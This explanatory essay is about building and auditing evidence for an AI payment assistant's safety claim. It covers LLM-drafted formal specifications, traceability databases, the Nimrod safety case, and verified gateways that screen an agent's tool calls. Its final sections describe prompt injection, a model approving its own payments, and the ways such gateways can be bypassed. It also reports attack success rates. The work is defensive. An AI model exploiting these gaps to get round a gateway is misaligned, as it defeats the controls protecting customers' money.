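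*Working Document* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025), the same team's longer survey, covers 94 papers. One tool in the survey correctly formalized 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. Another, which translates English into temporal logic, reached 94.4% accuracy on public datasets. In a different subject area, its accuracy started at 27% and rose to 78% only after people worked with the model to improve the prompts.

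A system can score highly at translating sentences into temporal logic without the hardest decision being tested, which is what real events the symbols should stand for. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the Req2LTL system reproduced the reference formula exactly for 94.5% to 96.7% of the sentences in three academic benchmarks. Those formulas are short and use placeholders instead of real events. Translating "some *b* comes before every *a*" correctly doesn't require deciding whether *b* should be any confirmation or a confirmation of this particular payment, which is the main difference between A and B.

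*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) used less tidy sentences. Within a few attempts, models correctly translated most of those that divided clearly into a trigger, a response and a period of time, but they kept failing on two requirements. How regular a sentence's structure was mattered more than how complicated it looked, so rewriting a requirement in an EARS pattern before formalizing it may well help.

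Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, use trace links to improve the drafts themselves. Their system, VeriSpecGen, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the description into atomic requirements, each about one property that a test can check. If the task is to find the most frequent number in a list, the requirements are that the list is not empty, that no other number occurs more often, and a rule for ties.
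2. The model writes tests for each requirement, including wrong answers that the specification should reject. The system records which requirements each test concerns.
3. The model drafts a specification in Lean, with separate clauses for separate requirements, and Lean tries to prove that the draft gives the right verdict on every test.
4. If a test fails, the system looks up the requirement behind it, and the model rewrites only the clause concerned. In the example, a draft accepted the wrong answer for a list with a tie, and the link led to the rule for ties.

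Once a draft passes, the model tries to invent further tests that break it.

With Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, this method raised the share of correct specifications on the VERINA benchmark from 59.0% to 86.6%. Tests alone, without the split into requirements, gave 73.8%. For a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tests alone lowered the share from 29.3% to 20.9%, while the full method raised it to 50.3%. A failed test is evidently much more useful when the model is also told which requirement the test concerns.

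VeriSpecGen still needs the right answer for each test, which it gets by running a program. In the VERINA experiments, a language model also wrote that program. If the program is based on a misreading of the description, its answers will push the specification towards the same misreading. VERINA has its own hidden tests, so the scores are a fair measure of the result, but a developer with a new safety requirement has no such tests.

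In a draft specification, a formula that is too loose is much harder to notice than one that is too strict or has a syntax error. A syntax error causes an immediate failure, and when a strict formula rejects correct behaviour, engineers soon ask why. But a loose formula accepts behaviour it should reject, so every test and log passes and nobody has a reason to look again.

Formula A is too loose, and models often make this kind of mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote contracts for short Python programs. Among the contracts that raised no false alarms on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty program.

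### Testing what the formula means

The most direct check is to show people example runs and ask whether the system should be allowed to behave that way. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes making this check part of drafting. In its proposed design, called REACT, a language model writes several readings of an ambiguous requirement in restricted English, and formal analysis finds runs that some readings allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each run until one reading is left, and FRET or a similar tool translates that reading into temporal logic. If A and B were two of the readings, the user would see the €800 payment and could reject it without reading either formula. The paper presents REACT as an early idea and gives no success rates.

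*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a similar method, TiCoder, which finds inputs on which several AI-written programs give different answers and asks the user which answers are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The tests that users approve can also be used to check later versions.

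Looking at a run that the specification accepts can reveal a missing requirement. Pressburger and colleagues wrote FRETish requirements for an experimental aircraft that takes off on rotors and cruises on wings. Their first set covered when the aircraft must change flight modes. Their tool then produced a run in which the aircraft jumped straight from wing-borne flight to rotor-only flight, skipping the modes in between. The requirements allowed this because nobody had written that the aircraft must stay in its current mode when no change is due.

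A developer can also generate runs by altering good ones. If the user confirms €80 and the altered run charges €90, the formula should reject it, and A would fail this test. Lahiri describes a case in which altered outputs exposed a mistake in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". GPT-4 had written it for finding the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list would satisfy it, as with the shop's sorting program.

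Example runs reveal a mistake in a formula only if a person or program produces a run that triggers it. Suppose the user confirms a payment and taps "cancel" ten seconds later, but the assistant pays anyway. Formula B accepts this run, because the confirmation is recent and the formula does not mention cancellation. The definition of "approved" in R1 does not settle whether a cancelled payment still counts as approved, since the user did tap the button to confirm it.

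A set of requirements is consistent if at least one run satisfies all of them. If the company also required every run to begin with a €1 service charge, a solver (a program that searches for ways to satisfy formulas) would find that this contradicts requirement B, because no confirmation can come before the first event.

Realizability is a stronger condition than consistency. A set of requirements is realizable if some system could satisfy them whatever its users and surroundings do. Formula B and the 30-second requirement are consistent, since a run in which the user taps once and the assistant pays once satisfies both. But suppose the user taps "confirm" again after the payment. Under the 30-second requirement, the assistant must then make another payment with the same identifier, which B forbids. The assistant cannot prevent the second tap, so the pair is unrealizable. The developer could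 fix this by giving each tap a new identifier, or by requiring a payment only for the first tap.

The requirements in the aircraft study included a switch to rotor-only flight within 10 clock ticks. The aircraft started at 120 knots and could lose at most 10 knots per tick, so it needed 10 ticks to slow to 20 knots and one more to change mode. FRET reported that the requirements were unrealizable with a limit of 10 ticks and realizable with 11. Pressburger and colleagues note that the tools for CLEAR can check consistency and completeness but not realizability.

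Neither check is very informative about B alone. An assistant that never pays satisfies B whatever the user does, so B is realizable. A is also realizable.

A formula holds vacuously if it holds only because its "if" part never comes true. For example, if the software logs each card payment as "charge" but B refers to "pay", every log satisfies B, even one full of unapproved charges. To detect this, a checker replaces the part after "then" with "false" and runs the check again. If the log still passes, it contains no "pay" event, so the original pass is not evidence that payments were approved. An auditor should ask for at least one accepted run that contains a payment.

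Two people, or two models, can formalize the same requirement separately, and a solver can then look for a run on which their formulas differ. The solver could produce the €800 run if one wrote A and the other wrote B, but it would find no difference if both wrote A.

Such shared mistakes are common among drafts from language models. Dai and colleagues asked a model 30 times to specify a function that finds the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is none. Five drafts were correct. Eight wrongly allowed −1 for any list, so a vote among the drafts would have chosen the wrong formula.

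Their remedy is to have the model write the requirement in two specially built languages that structure the same formula differently. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This made shared mistakes less common but did not eliminate them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, two wrong drafts matched 10% of the time when both were written in one ordinary language and 6% of the time when they were written in the paired languages. On an easier benchmark, the rate fell only from 25% to 22%.

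The method also accepted far fewer specifications than voting on LiveCodeBench, where the initial drafts contained a correct specification for only 13% of tasks. Voting accepted specifications for 49% of tasks, so many of those must have been wrong, while the paired languages accepted them for 9%. Even so, only 50% to 81% of the specifications the method accepted were correct, depending on the model and benchmark, under the more lenient of two scoring thresholds. The models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, were fairly small, and larger ones might do better. An auditor should treat agreement between two drafts as useful evidence but still read the formula.

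**Translation back into English.** A model can also translate the formula back into English so that someone can compare it with the requirement. Formula A would become something like "some confirmation comes before every payment", and a reader comparing this with R1 might notice that the payee and amount are missing.

Automating the comparison removes much of the benefit. In the automated version, a model turns the English translation back into a formula, and a solver compares the new formula with the original. If both translations are accurate, the result is still formula A, so the solver would confirm the match and the loss of the payee and amount would go undetected. Dai and colleagues found that this procedure accepted specifications for 52% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, four times the share for which any initial draft was correct. The procedure can detect a translation that garbles the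 formula, but a person has to judge whether the English matches what was intended.

### Agreeing on what to prove

All these checks compare the formula with something people have written down or approved, such as an example run, a second formula or an English sentence, rather than directly with what people intended. Dai and colleagues treat an intention as the set of behaviours the user has in mind. They point out that software cannot test whether a formula matches this set, because only the user knows what is in it. Lahiri likewise concludes that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct.

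In one of Dai and colleagues' cases, the task was to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside a second word. The description did not say what the answer should be if the second word was empty. In one of the paired languages, eight of ten drafts required the answer "false" for that case, while in the other all ten required "true". The disagreement exposed the ambiguity, but no further analysis of the formulas could have shown which answer the task's writer wanted.

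A public safety claim is harder still, because there is no single user to ask. The travel company, its customers and a regulator may each understand "approval" differently. Their interests also differ, because a looser formula makes the company's claim easier to support and protects customers less.

Famous theorems rarely have this problem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before anyone had a proof. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They could confirm that it proved exactly the statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.

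Statements in mathematics also need careful reading when their definitions are new. The Xena post describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed so. Mathematicians can at least compare such code with a theorem whose meaning they agree on, whereas people must first settle what the payment claim means.

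Proofs have become much easier to produce. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems", both formally and informally. A travel company may soon find it easy to get a proof that its payment software satisfies B. But the proof would not help its staff and customers agree on whether an approval should last 60 seconds, or whether it should remain valid after someone taps "cancel". An auditor should therefore ask for the example runs that people accepted and rejected, and for those people's names, because these are the most direct record of what anyone meant by the formula.

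## Recording the links and querying them

The travel company now has a claim, three requirements and a formula that covers two of them. If it stores these items and the trace links between them in a database, an auditor can query the database to find out what supports the claim. If the items are instead scattered across a press release, a spreadsheet, a code repository and somebody's email, the auditor has to ask the staff, and ask again after every software update.

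### Items, links and versions

Each item in the database has an identifier and a type, such as "requirement" or "evidence record". Each trace link also has a type, and three types are enough for the payment claim. "Derives from" connects a requirement to the claim or broader requirement behind it. "Formalizes" connects a formal specification to a requirement, and "verifies" connects an evidence record to whatever it checks.

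Suppose the company has proved that version 1.4 of its payment software satisfies formula B. The database then holds six items:

| Item | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| C1: "never makes a payment without the user's approval" | Safety claim | |
| R1: approved payee and amount | Requirement | derives from C1 |
| R2: approved within 60 seconds | Requirement | derives from C1 |
| R3: user not misled | Requirement | derives from C1 |
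| B | Formal specification | formalizes R1 and R2 |
| P1: proof for version 1.4, verdict "pass" | Evidence record | verifies B |

Because the links have types, software can reject some incorrect links as people enter them, such as one that records a requirement as verifying a claim. All the links point upwards, from P1 towards the company's announcement.

A chain of links must never lead back to its start. Suppose an engineer records that the approval log is reliable because it agrees with the run-time monitor, and that the monitor is reliable because it agrees with the log. A query for unsupported items would miss both, although nothing outside the pair supports either. Two requirements that derive from each other cause a similar problem, because each appears to have a source but neither traces back to anything the company published. Software can detect such a circle and reject the link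 that closes it, but not circular reasoning within the text of a single document.

Items change, so a link should also record which versions it connects. If someone raises the limit in R2 from 60 seconds to five minutes, the link from B remains, but B now formalizes an old version of R2. Engineers call this a suspect link. Correcting a spelling mistake in R2 would also make the link suspect, so a person has to decide whether it still holds.

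An evidence record also needs a note of exactly what the evidence establishes. AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for building assurance cases, stores this note as an "evidence assertion", along with the source of the evidence, according to *Ontology-integrated Model-based Assurance Cases* (2020). The assertion for P1 would be "payment software 1.4 satisfies B", which is much narrower than "payments are safe".

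### Collecting evidence from many tools

The evidence about an aircraft comes from many suppliers, whose tools store requirements, test procedures and results in different formats. DARPA set up the Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme to help certifiers judge such evidence faster. Several teams, including the DesCert project of Shankar and colleagues, produced evidence, and others assembled it into assurance cases. The teams shared a database called the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK).

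RACK stores everything as triples, three-part statements such as "B formalizes R1". An ontology of about 7,800 lines defines the kinds of item and the links each kind may have. RACK's developers wrote the ontology in a restricted English, so engineers on the other teams could read it and propose changes at fortnightly meetings. Software converts the ontology into a standard web format.

RACK checks data in three stages. During loading, it rejects badly formed dates and numbers, and its standard loading templates also reject links to items that do not exist. After all the data is loaded, RACK checks rules about quantity, such as that every requirement has a description, because half-loaded data would break many of these rules. The last stage is queries specific to the field, such as one that counts the tests that trace to no requirement. RACK can load 2.5 million triples in under 15 minutes,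 including the first stage of checks.

Suppliers may also use different names for the same item, such as "REQ-12" and "REQ12". RACK includes a tool that scores likely duplicates. A person makes the final decision, because names that differ by one character can refer to different things, as "SRS_Req1" and "SRS_Req2" probably do. RACK then merges the duplicates in a copy of the data and keeps the originals, so a reviewer can check the merge.

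Engineers query the triples with SPARQL, a standard language for such data. It suits traceability because it can follow a chain of links of any length. An aircraft system may have one requirement that three narrower requirements satisfy, each with several more beneath it, and whoever writes the query may not know how many layers there are. In SPARQL, a plus sign after a link's name means "follow this link one or more times". With such operators, one short query can start from any system or requirement and return every test result beneath it, marked as passed, failed or indeterminate.

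RACK comes with more than 30 ready-made queries. Some find requirements with no tests, with a failed test, or with no passing test.

### Searching an assurance case

The assurance case, which holds the reasoning connecting test results to a claim, can be too long to search by eye. Denney and Pai's *Automated Assurance Cases* mentions a preliminary safety case for airport surveillance that ran to 200 pages, and arguments in which a single slice had more than 500 nodes.

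Denney and Pai developed AdvoCATE at NASA's Ames Research Center. The tool stores arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way of drawing an argument as linked boxes for claims, strategies and evidence. In their example, a regulator wants to know which parts of the case for an unmanned aircraft address two particular airworthiness regulations. An engineer translates this into a query for every claim whose label cites either regulation, and everything that supports those claims. AdvoCATE draws the matching parts as a separate diagram and marks where it has hidden the rest. If an engineer forgot to label a relevant claim, the regulator would not see it.

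Engineers can use the same query language to count claims. One of Denney and Pai's measures is the percentage of claims that are undeveloped, meaning that nobody has finished supporting them. If 12 of 60 claims were undeveloped, the measure would be 20%. Engineers can also calculate it for a single hazard, which helps them decide where to put more effort.

The 2020 version of AdvoCATE can search hazards and requirements as well as arguments. Its example is an autonomous underwater vehicle whose controller learned by trial and error. One query finds the requirements on the vehicle's route planner meant to reduce the danger from a fin that has jammed or come off. An engineer redesigning the planner would want to know about these requirements.

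In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai say that a claim that software is correct should come with the specification, an assumption that the specification is valid, and a reason why the software matters for safety. The travel company would therefore record an assumption that B means what R1 and R2 mean, and link it to the example runs that people accepted or rejected.

An auditor may use a different tool from the developer, and tools have often stored GSN in incompatible ways. The Object Management Group, a standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) as a common format. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains version 2.0, released in March 2018. Unlike GSN, which describes evidence in ordinary language, SACM has a built-in way to link that description to the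 actual file. SACM can also store counter-arguments. An auditor could attach one to the payment case stating that the proof concerns version 1.4 but customers are using 1.5, and anyone who later received the case would receive the objection with it.

SACM had no graphical notation at the time, so its models were tedious to write directly. Wei and colleagues recommended drawing the argument in GSN and converting it to SACM.

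### Keeping requirements beside the code

*Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, which is designed for the many software teams that will never adopt tools built for aircraft. VNVSPEC stores requirements as structured text files next to the program's code, so programmers can review changes to requirements the way they review changes to code.

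VNVSPEC has three levels. The top level describes what the user needs, the middle level adds a measure and a threshold, and the bottom level is a test, a proof or some other check. In one example, a medical service must not return a diagnosis when the image quality is too poor. A narrower requirement makes this measurable, and a test checks that the service returns no diagnosis for any blurred image. The software rejects circular links when it builds the graph.

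VNVSPEC collects test results from the team's existing tools, rather than running the tests itself, and stores each one as "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". A skipped test, for example, is "inconclusive" because it does not show whether the system meets the requirement. VNVSPEC's plugin for pytest, a common testing tool, also adds an "inconclusive" record for any requirement that should have a test but has none.

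Arief and colleagues first applied VNVSPEC to itself. They wrote 36 requirements for it, and its regular test suite contains 576 tests. The report released with version 0.3.2 had passing evidence for 33 of the requirements, and the tests linked to the other three passed when the team ran them again. This shows that the format can describe a real program. But the project's history up to that version shows no change that the self-check blocked or reversed, so Arief and colleagues leave open whether it catches real defects.

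They then measured VNVSPEC's speed on artificial specifications of 10 to 10,000 requirements. At the largest size, it built the graph in 0.12 seconds and checked the wording of every requirement in 0.35 seconds, though loading the file took about 10 seconds. Building the graph took about 30 times as long for 10,000 requirements as for 1,000, so it could become slow for much larger specifications, but a travel company with a few dozen requirements would not notice a delay.

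The last experiment tested the wording checker. Arief and colleagues inserted four kinds of defect into each of the 36 requirements, one at a time:

| Defect | Requirements in which the checker found it |
|---|---|
| Adding "where possible and as appropriate" | 36 of 36 |
| Deleting the acceptance criteria | 36 of 36 |
| Adding "fast and user-friendly" | 17 of 36 |
| Adding a second "shall" clause | 0 of 36 |

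The checker caught every escape clause because "as appropriate" was already on its list of forbidden phrases, so the perfect score shows less than it seems to. "Fast" and "user-friendly" were not on the list. The checker flagged 17 requirements only because the added phrase contained "and", which it treats as a sign of two requirements in one sentence. The other 19 already contained a conjunction, so the new one made no difference. A simple rule that looks for a second "shall" would have caught 33 of the 36 defects in the last row. The checker takes few resources to run, but a requirement that passes it may still be vague.

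VNVSPEC's developers ran all these tests and chose the defects themselves. They could not report any use by an independent team.

### Running the queries on the payment claim

Four queries find most of the gaps in a set of links. Here are their results for the payment claim before and after the company updates its payment software from version 1.4 to 1.5:

| Query | Version 1.4 on sale | Version 1.5 on sale |
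|---|---|---|
| Which requirements have no formal specification? | R3 | R3 |
| Which specifications have no evidence? | None | None |
| Which tests have no requirement? | None | None |
| Which evidence is older than the current version? | None | P1 |

Two of the three requirements have a formal specification, so coverage is 2 of 3. The update does not change this figure, even though it leaves the company with no evidence about the software its customers use. The second query doesn't reveal the problem either, because P1 still exists.

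A more useful query combines the conditions. In simplified SPARQL, it looks like this:

```
SELECT ?requirement WHERE {
  ?requirement type Requirement .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?specification formalizes ?requirement .
    ?record verifies ?specification .
    ?record verdict "pass" .
    ?record softwareVersion ?version .
    PaymentSoftware currentVersion ?version .
  }
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks for the computer to fill. For each requirement, it looks for a specification and a passing evidence record for the version now on sale. It returns the requirements for which it finds no such pair, which are R3 before the update and R1, R2 and R3 after it.

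If the update changed only the colour of a button, the proof probably still holds. The query cannot determine that, so the company has to run the proof again on version 1.5 or show that the code covered by the proof is identical. R3 needs a separate query, one that lists requirements with no formal specification. R3 would stay on that list even if reviewers read thousands of the assistant's messages and found none misleading.

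A fifth query finds everything that a change affects. Suppose the company wants to raise the limit in R2 to five minutes. Following the links in reverse from R2 leads to B, which someone must rewrite, and then to P1, which proved the old formula. A query that stopped there would miss R1, which is unchanged but has lost its evidence because it relied on the same proof. The query therefore has to go down from the change to everything built on it, then up to every requirement and claim that those items supported.

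### Gaps in real projects

Queries like these find gaps even where engineers have strong reasons to keep complete links. In *Traceability gap analysis for assessing the conformance of software traceability* (2015), Rempel, Mäder and colleagues wrote software that works out from a safety guideline which kinds of item must link to which, then compares the result with a project's records. They applied it to seven safety-critical software systems, none of which fully conformed to its guideline.

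Seven systems is a small sample, and a project can fall short of full conformance because of one missing link or hundreds. The result also concerns whether the links existed and were consistent, not whether the systems were safe. Even so, a company that starts tracing claims about an AI assistant should expect its first queries to return a long list of missing or inconsistent links. Arief and colleagues did not measure how often hand-made links go out of date, although VNVSPEC exists partly because they do.

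### How a complete graph can mislead

A company can also make the list of gaps disappear without improving its evidence.

VNVSPEC can create "verifies" links automatically by scanning a project's files for requirement identifiers. This saves a lot of typing, but an identifier in a file does not show that the file tests anything. A code comment such as "R1: write a test later" could become a "verifies" link.

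Some verdicts may also be uninformative. In version 0.3.2, VNVSPEC's adapters for PyTorch and HuggingFace, two popular toolkits for building AI models, record "pass" by default without evaluating the acceptance criteria. Each project must supply its own rule for deciding the verdict. If it doesn't, a "pass" shows little more than that the adapter ran. An auditor can test for this by connecting a model that should fail.

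VNVSPEC stores the time of each record but sets no limit on its age. This is harmless for tests that run again after every change, but a result from an expensive hardware test could remain in the database for years. The SPARQL query compares versions instead of dates because a record made after the latest release can still concern older software. This would happen if an engineer reran the payment proof on a saved copy of version 1.4 after version 1.5 came out.

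Rules for combining verdicts can also hide a gap. VNVSPEC calculates its overall verdict from all the evidence records and does not propagate verdicts along the links. By default, one failure makes the overall verdict "fail", and one inconclusive record makes it "inconclusive". But the pytest plugin adds an inconclusive record only for requirements that tests are supposed to verify, and the company would check R3 by having people review messages. R3 could therefore have no record, and under the rule as Arief and colleagues describe it, the overall verdict could still be "pass".

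A team may also overlook a new gap. The plugin can stop a software build when a test fails, but not when a result is inconclusive. VNVSPEC's comparison of two reports lists new failures and missing evidence, but it leaves out any requirement that has gone from "pass" to "inconclusive", for example because an upgrade caused its test to be skipped. VNVSPEC also does not flag suspect links, although the older open-source tools Doorstop and OpenFastTrace do.

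The wording of a query matters just as much. One of AdvoCATE's queries for the underwater vehicle finds claims about the learned controller that eventually rest on at least one piece of verification evidence. A claim with ten lines of support would match even if only one ended in a test and the other nine were unfinished. The query also searches for the controller's name in the text, so it would miss a claim that used a different name.

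An empty result can mean that there is no problem or no data. When the auditor searched for tests without a requirement, the payment database returned none because it contains no tests. RACK's reports can count an empty result as a success, but they can also show how many items of each type the database contains. An auditor who read that count first would see that nobody had loaded the tests.

The company could easily raise its coverage figure without making its customers safer. Deleting R3, for example, would raise coverage from 2 of 3 to 2 of 2. An auditor who keeps an earlier copy of the database can ask why R3 disappeared. Requirements that nobody ever wrote are harder to notice. The user who taps "cancel" before the assistant pays is still unprotected, but no query will return that gap because the database has no item for it.

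### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Most likely, fuel overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the safety case had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

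BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the first two phases of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the inquiry's account of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At meetings in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

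A query for open hazards would have exposed this at once and returned H73, the danger that destroyed the aircraft. But the Ministry's team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", which the inquiry found it plainly was not. The same query would then no longer have returned H73, because its entry was complete even though the rating was wrong.

The people involved had largely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. The inquiry concluded that this assumption had turned writing the safety case into a "tickbox" exercise. Shankar and colleagues also conclude that the case distracted attention from the simple requirement that fuel must not meet a source of ignition outside the engine's combustion chamber. An engineer who started from that requirement could have inspected the bay where the duct ran without reading the rest of the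 case.

Haddon-Cave criticises audits of military safety cases for examining the process instead of the substance. He cites a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. A trace database makes such trails much quicker to follow, so an auditor could easily repeat the mistake. Haddon-Cave also repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, one of the originators of GSN, that elaborate hyperlinked diagrams make people overconfident and that nobody can judge an argument by counting its nodes.

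He still regards safety cases as invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to show that the equipment is safe. He also recommended giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped with the original, and very few knew that it existed. At the travel company, the equivalent people are the support staff who handle disputed charges, who may well have heard from a customer who tapped "cancel" and was charged anyway.

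## Proofs and run-time checks on the software around the model

P1, the only evidence record in the travel company's database, is a proof that the payment software, an ordinary program, satisfies formula B. Nobody could prove the same about the language model that talks to customers, because the model might request any payment at any time. An attacker can also insert instructions into a web page or search result that the model reads, which is called prompt injection.

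To charge a card, though, the model has to write a request, known as a tool call, which other software carries out. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends putting the controls on tool calls and treating the model as untrusted. Kumar and Jha do the same in their travel-booking specification, whose rules on confirmation and total spending must hold whatever the search results contain. Such rules limit what can happen to the customer's money, whatever the model writes.

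The strongest evidence for a safety claim usually concerns the software around the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole pipeline that contains a large language model as currently impractical. But a program in the surrounding software, such as one that decides whether to allow a payment, can be small enough to prove correct.

### How a gateway decides on a payment

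A gateway is a run-time monitor placed between the model and its tools. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe one in enough detail to follow a single payment through it. Suppose the model proposes to pay an airline €180:

1. The gateway receives the tool call before the bank does and treats it as untrusted data.
2. It collects facts from sources that the model cannot edit, such as the account database and the store of confirmations. If the model or a search result states that the user has approved the payment, that does not count as a confirmation.
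3. It checks the call and these facts against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the payment, the gateway first records that the payment has started and then contacts the bank.
5. It records whether the payment succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. If the policy forbids the payment, the gateway instead tells the model which rule failed and adds a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

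The sequence in step 4 prevents double charges. If the bank doesn't reply, the gateway has already marked the confirmation as used, so the model cannot try again with it. The customer may have to confirm a second time.

LeanGuard's policies contain permits, which allow a class of actions, requirements, which add conditions, and forbids, which block actions outright. The gateway decides as follows, where *p*, *r* and *f* are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call:

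allow ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(*f*₁ ∨ *f*₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors

The gateway allows a payment only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, and no forbid holds. Under the last condition, it blocks the payment if, for example, the confirmation has no amount in the database, which engineers call failing closed.

The rules can refer to earlier events and time limits, as formula B does. They can also use "since", so the company could require that the user has not tapped "cancel" since confirming. LeanGuard's own confirmations already stop counting once the user revokes them, so LeanGuard would block the cancelled payment that formula B accepts.

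In Kumar and Jha's design, the gateway would also reject any charge that takes the session over its spending limit, because ten hotel payments could each have a valid confirmation but together exceed the user's budget.

### What a proof of the gateway covers

Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever their gateway allows a call, the call satisfies the policy. They defined the policy language's meaning separately, in a Lean library for temporal logic, and proved that the gateway's program agrees with that definition for every possible history of events. Without the separate definition, the proof could be circular, because "satisfies the policy" might just mean that the gateway allows the call. Lean checks the proofs when the developer builds the policy, so customers don't have to wait for proofs at run time. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for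 an unfinished proof.

The guarantee holds only if the facts in step 2 are accurate and every call that matters passes through the gateway. It also depends on the confirmation record being correct, because the proof does not cover the software that turns a customer's "yes, go ahead" into that record. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and got some of the records wrong.

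Other verified gateways have similar limits. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves properties of a gateway that checks that an approval exists and then uses it up. The gateway does not check whether the person who approved the action judged correctly. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time. If two payments arrived at once, the gateway might accept the same approval for both.

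Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, monitors what an agent's commands do to files and networks. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) list the parts they trust without proof, including the operating system's core, the network proxy, the software that infers what each command does, and Lean's compiler. An auditor should ask for such a list with every proof, because a fault in one of those parts can break the guarantee even when the proof is valid.

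### Cedar, a policy language in commercial use

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing access rules. A gateway service that uses it has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). With a policy attached, the gateway blocks every tool call that the policy does not explicitly permit.

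Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a simple model of the Cedar policy language in Lean and proved seven properties of it. For example, a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, and the order of the policies never changes the decision. The engine that customers use is a separate Rust program, about nine times as long as the Lean model. Every day, the team runs both on millions of random inputs to check that they agree. They did not try to prove the Rust code correct because they judged that the tools were not yet good enough. The team found four bugs while writing the model and the proofs, and another 21 through testing. A claim about Cedar's production engine therefore needs two evidence records, one for the proof about the model and one for the tests that compare the model with the engine.

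AWS can also compare two versions of a policy mathematically. *Cedar* (2024), the paper on the language's design, describes a verified program that translates policies into formulas for a solver. In AWS's example, a developer adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. The analysis shows that the new version allows more discounts because the exception now applies less often, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. The travel company could run this comparison on every policy change and store the result as an evidence record.

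Cedar could not enforce formula B on its own. AWS left loops and stateful operations out of the language to make policies fast to check and easy to analyse, so a Cedar policy cannot search past events for a confirmation. The policy could require a field called "confirmed" to be true, but other software, which the proofs about Cedar do not cover, would have to find the confirmation, compare the payee and amount, and check the 60-second limit.

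The "confirmed" field must also come from a source that the model cannot influence. In another of AWS's examples, the customer's membership tier comes from a signed token, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. If "confirmed" also came from the tool call, the model could approve its own payments.

Unlike LeanGuard, Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a forbid policy that refers to a misspelled field would block nothing. Cedar's validator is designed to catch such mistakes beforehand. An auditor should therefore check that the company runs it on every policy.

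### Error rates and costs

AWS's account of its gateway gives no error rates, but several research teams have measured error rates for their own gateways. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a gateway with rules that a language model first drafted from a written policy. Yu's team and Sankar's team both used τ²-bench, in which AI agents handle requests from simulated customers under a written company policy. Sankar's team also used DTap, a collection of prompt-injection attacks and harmless tasks.

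| System and test | Without the gateway | With the gateway | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench | At least 33 forbidden calls | None | Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, DTap | 57.9% of direct attacks succeeded | 5.9% | Task success fell from 53.1% to 12.5% |
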